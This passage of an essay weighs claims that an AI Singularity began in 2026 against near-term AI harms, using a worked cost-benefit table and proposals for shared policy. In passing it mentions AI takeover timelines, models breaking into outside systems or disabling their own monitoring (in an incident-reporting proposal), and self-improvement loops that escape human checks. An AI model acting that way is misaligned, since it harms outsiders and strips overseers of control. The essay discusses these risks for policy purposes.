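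These results show that AI can do difficult scientific work whose answers can be checked. They don't show how much faster science as a whole is moving, which Clark's definition depends on. The definition also lacks a threshold. For centuries, no individual has been able to follow all of science, so something more must have changed for the Singularity to have begun in 2026. One possible measure is the backlog of machine-made results that no person yet understands. If the backlog grows every month in mathematics but not in medicine, then by this measure the Singularity has begun only in mathematics.

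Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, says that the Singularity has started but is "wildly unevenly distributed" (quoted in Tabarrok 2026, *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*). He still unloads his own dishwasher, but he doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again. He thinks the news of September 2026, sent back 20 years, would clearly have looked like the start of a Singularity. This test helps guard against raising the standard for a Singularity as technology improves, but it can't show how quickly the change will spread beyond mathematics.

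Clark's economic scenario is also milder than the word "Singularity" suggests. In Anthropic's modeling, US GDP reaches $44 trillion by 2030 if AI can do a broad range of tasks on its own and businesses adopt it quickly. Furman's figures imply that GDP was about $34 trillion in 2026, so the scenario requires about 7% annual growth. That would be extraordinary if Clark adjusted for inflation, but unremarkable by the standards of the 1970s if he didn't. Either way, it is far below the 20% that Nordhaus counted as an economic singularity.

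Two days after the lecture, Quiggin (2026) took the opposite view in *The Singularity has been postponed*. His subtitle places superhuman AI 20 years away, "like fusion power". Fusion has been a couple of decades away for generations, so the subtitle is more a joke about receding dates than a forecast for 2046. In the 2005 review that he reposted, he argues that progress was very fast in computing and slow almost everywhere else. Kurzweil's book had taken six weeks to reach him from America, at least as long as it would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship, although he could download shelves of other books in minutes.

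The example explains well why large technical advances can have modest effects. It is less relevant to whether AI can speed up AI research, which involves no shipping, though it does need chips and power plants. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 but grants that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their usefulness at work. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the shortest timeline. He thought that AIs could potentially take over within six to 12 months, and called for a pause until developers had much better control and security, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

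### Preparing before the date is known

People who put the Singularity first can argue, without relying on Christiano's date, that the stakes are far larger than those of any present harm, that some of the losses would be permanent, and that preparation takes years. As an example of the last point, Clark said he had told governments for ten years that they would need electricity and data centers to benefit from AI, and few listened. Most of the capacity is now in the United States, China and increasingly the Middle East, and a country that changes its mind today can't catch up by next year. Safety rules also take time, because they require trained inspectors, tests that work, and agreements between rivals who don't trust each other.

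One objection is that much of this work could wait until AI can help with it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) examine which problems people could leave to a well-behaved superintelligence. Some problems arise, and some opportunities to act close, before such a system is available. For example, if a small group used AI to seize power, better advice from a later system would not help anyone else. Separating urgent problems from those that can wait is valuable because it shortens the list of things to do now.

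In the autumn of 2026, AI companies began to propose limits on their own pace. The Next Web reported that on November 30, about a week after Pachocki proposed shared limits, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI backed the idea and said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate a few days later, despite his objections to the yardstick. Clark had ended his lecture by calling for slow and deliberate development of the technology.

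AI companies' support for limits is some evidence that they take the danger seriously, since limits could cost them money. But they give up little by proposing limits that don't yet bind anyone. They also have commercial reasons to want shared limits, because a company that stops alone loses customers to its competitors, and shared limits can protect the companies already ahead. Outsiders will learn much more when a company first delays a valuable model because it has reached a limit.

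### Why stop at ten years?

The near-term argument relies on the computing trend for ten years and then drops it, so its defenders need a reason to stop there.

Forecast errors grow with lead time, but that doesn't make the distant event safe to ignore. Suppose a forecaster expects a Singularity in 20 years and describes the uncertainty with a bell curve. The chance that it comes within ten years is about 2% if the standard error is five years, and 16% if it is ten. Greater uncertainty about the date therefore makes the Singularity more likely to arrive in the decade that is supposed to get attention first.

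Another answer is that the process behind the trend may change, as it did for processors around 2005. But such changes can also happen within ten years, and they can speed progress up, so this answer counts against near-term forecasts too.

Defenders have a stronger reply when they say that effects don't grow in step with computing, as the slow growth of the employment gap among young workers suggests. But this reply contradicts the argument's second premise, that they do. Defenders can still use payroll records and counts of software flaws to warn about those effects. For the near term, that argument is sounder than the original, and it doesn't depend on exponential growth.

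Defenders can also accept the trend's direction but doubt its speed. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks belief in imminent superintelligence into three claims, about self-improving AI, superhuman ability and the transformation of society. Each combines a direction with a speed and scale. A person can agree that AI will automate more and more of its own development and still doubt that this will happen within a few years. This view gives a practical reason to look only ten years ahead. People in 2036 will know more than people do now, so they can deal with what comes later, provided that preparing for it does not take too long.

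### A worked comparison

Suppose a government has another $1 billion to spend on reducing harm from AI. It can estimate the expected saving from each use of the money:

expected saving = probability of the harm × loss if it happens × share of the loss that the money prevents

The last term measures tractability, or how much difference effort makes. Subtracting the years that preparation takes from the years until the harm gives the latest time to start. The figures below are invented, and the catastrophe is assumed to be 100 times as bad as the present harm.

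| Use of the money | Probability | Loss | Share prevented | Expected saving | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present harm | 100% | $100 billion | 5% | $5 billion | Now |
| Catastrophe in 20 years, 5 years to prepare | 10% | $10 trillion | 1% | $10 billion | In 15 years |
| Catastrophe in 20 years, 20 years to prepare | 10% | $10 trillion | 1% | $10 billion | Now |
| The same, but less likely | 1% | $10 trillion | 1% | $1 billion | Now |
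| The same, but harder to prevent | 10% | $10 trillion | 0.1% | $1 billion | Now |

If preparing for the catastrophe takes five years, the government should spend this year's money on the present harm and turn to the catastrophe later. If preparing takes 20 years, the catastrophe comes first, although its date hasn't changed. Even then, the present harm comes first if the catastrophe is ten times less likely or ten times harder to prevent. The catastrophe's distance in time affects the ranking only through the table's last column.

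When the date is uncertain, it is risky to delay preparation until the last moment the forecast allows. The forecast is 20 years, with a standard error of ten. If a government waits 15 years and then spends five preparing, it will be too late half the time. If it starts now, it will be too late only about 7% of the time. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to start early, although it serves as a reason to wait in the near-term argument.

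The arithmetic is easy to abuse. On the table's figures, the money should go to guarding against the catastrophe if its probability is above 5%. If someone raises the loss a thousandfold to include all future generations, a probability above 0.005% is enough, and no one can estimate the chance of an unprecedented event that precisely. Tractability is just as hard to estimate, and a badly designed safeguard could make matters worse. The calculation is most useful for showing which estimate a disagreement depends on. Smith and Christiano, for example, could agree about the stakes and still disagree about what to do.

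The table also covers only the next billion dollars. The easiest remedies for any danger get used first, so each additional billion prevents less. A sensible budget will usually fund both kinds of work. The research organization RAND recommends something similar for the United States. According to the summary in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), RAND advises that the path to superintelligence is so uncertain that the country should invest now in keeping its options open, including by learning to monitor the most advanced AI systems, building technology to verify agreements, and preparing emergency plans.

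### Work that serves both aims

Some researchers reject the choice between near-term and long-term concerns. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019 that the division into two camps was a mistake and that the connections between their concerns deserved more attention. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone added in 2020 that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four questions: how advanced the AI is, how far off its impacts are, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. The answer to one question doesn't determine the others. A biased welfare algorithm may use old technology and still affect families for decades, while superintelligence in 2028 would be advanced AI with extreme impacts in the near term.

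An incident-reporting rule can serve both people who prioritize near-term harms and those who prioritize distant ones. If the law required AI developers to tell a regulator whenever a model broke into an outside system or disabled its own monitoring, the companies whose systems it entered could repair the damage. Over several years, the same reports would show whether newer models escape control more often, which is the kind of trend data that forecasters of more distant dangers lack.

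The regulator would also need to know how many hours the models work to judge whether control is getting worse. If developers report 40 incidents in one year and 80 in the next, but the models worked three times as many hours in the second year, the number of incidents per hour fell by a third.

Even this policy involves a compromise. Victims want quick publication, whereas researchers want to hear about near misses, which companies would rather hide. To encourage such reports in American aviation, NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. An AI regulator could publish reports of attacks on outsiders at once and keep near misses confidential.

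Narayanan, a leading defender of the "normal technology" view, thinks human bottlenecks in research are good because they give people chances to check what AI is doing. He thinks people could lose control in a fully closed loop, in which AI improves itself without them, and he considers regulating such loops more important and tractable than limiting computing power. People who fear an intelligence explosion could also support a law on closed loops, which would give the two sides another rule in common, though Narayanan would expect it to apply rarely.

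Pacing is harder to agree on, because it delays near-term benefits to reduce a more speculative risk. Suppose a worldwide delay of one year postpones medical treatments that would have saved a million people. Counting only people alive today, the delay saves more lives than it loses, in expectation, if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion by more than one in 8,000. Someone who puts that chance at 10%, and thinks an extra year of safety work would lower it to 9.9%, a reduction of one in 1,000, should favor the delay. But if only the careful companies stop and a careless one takes the lead, the chance of catastrophe could rise despite the million deaths.

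Clark's lecture contained the same conflict. He urged governments to build laboratories and speed up drug testing so that people could benefit from AI's discoveries sooner, but he also asked for slower development of the AI that would make them. People who put present effects first will not all agree on whether to slow development either. A delay hurts a patient waiting for a treatment, but it may give a graduate more time to find a first job in an occupation exposed to AI.
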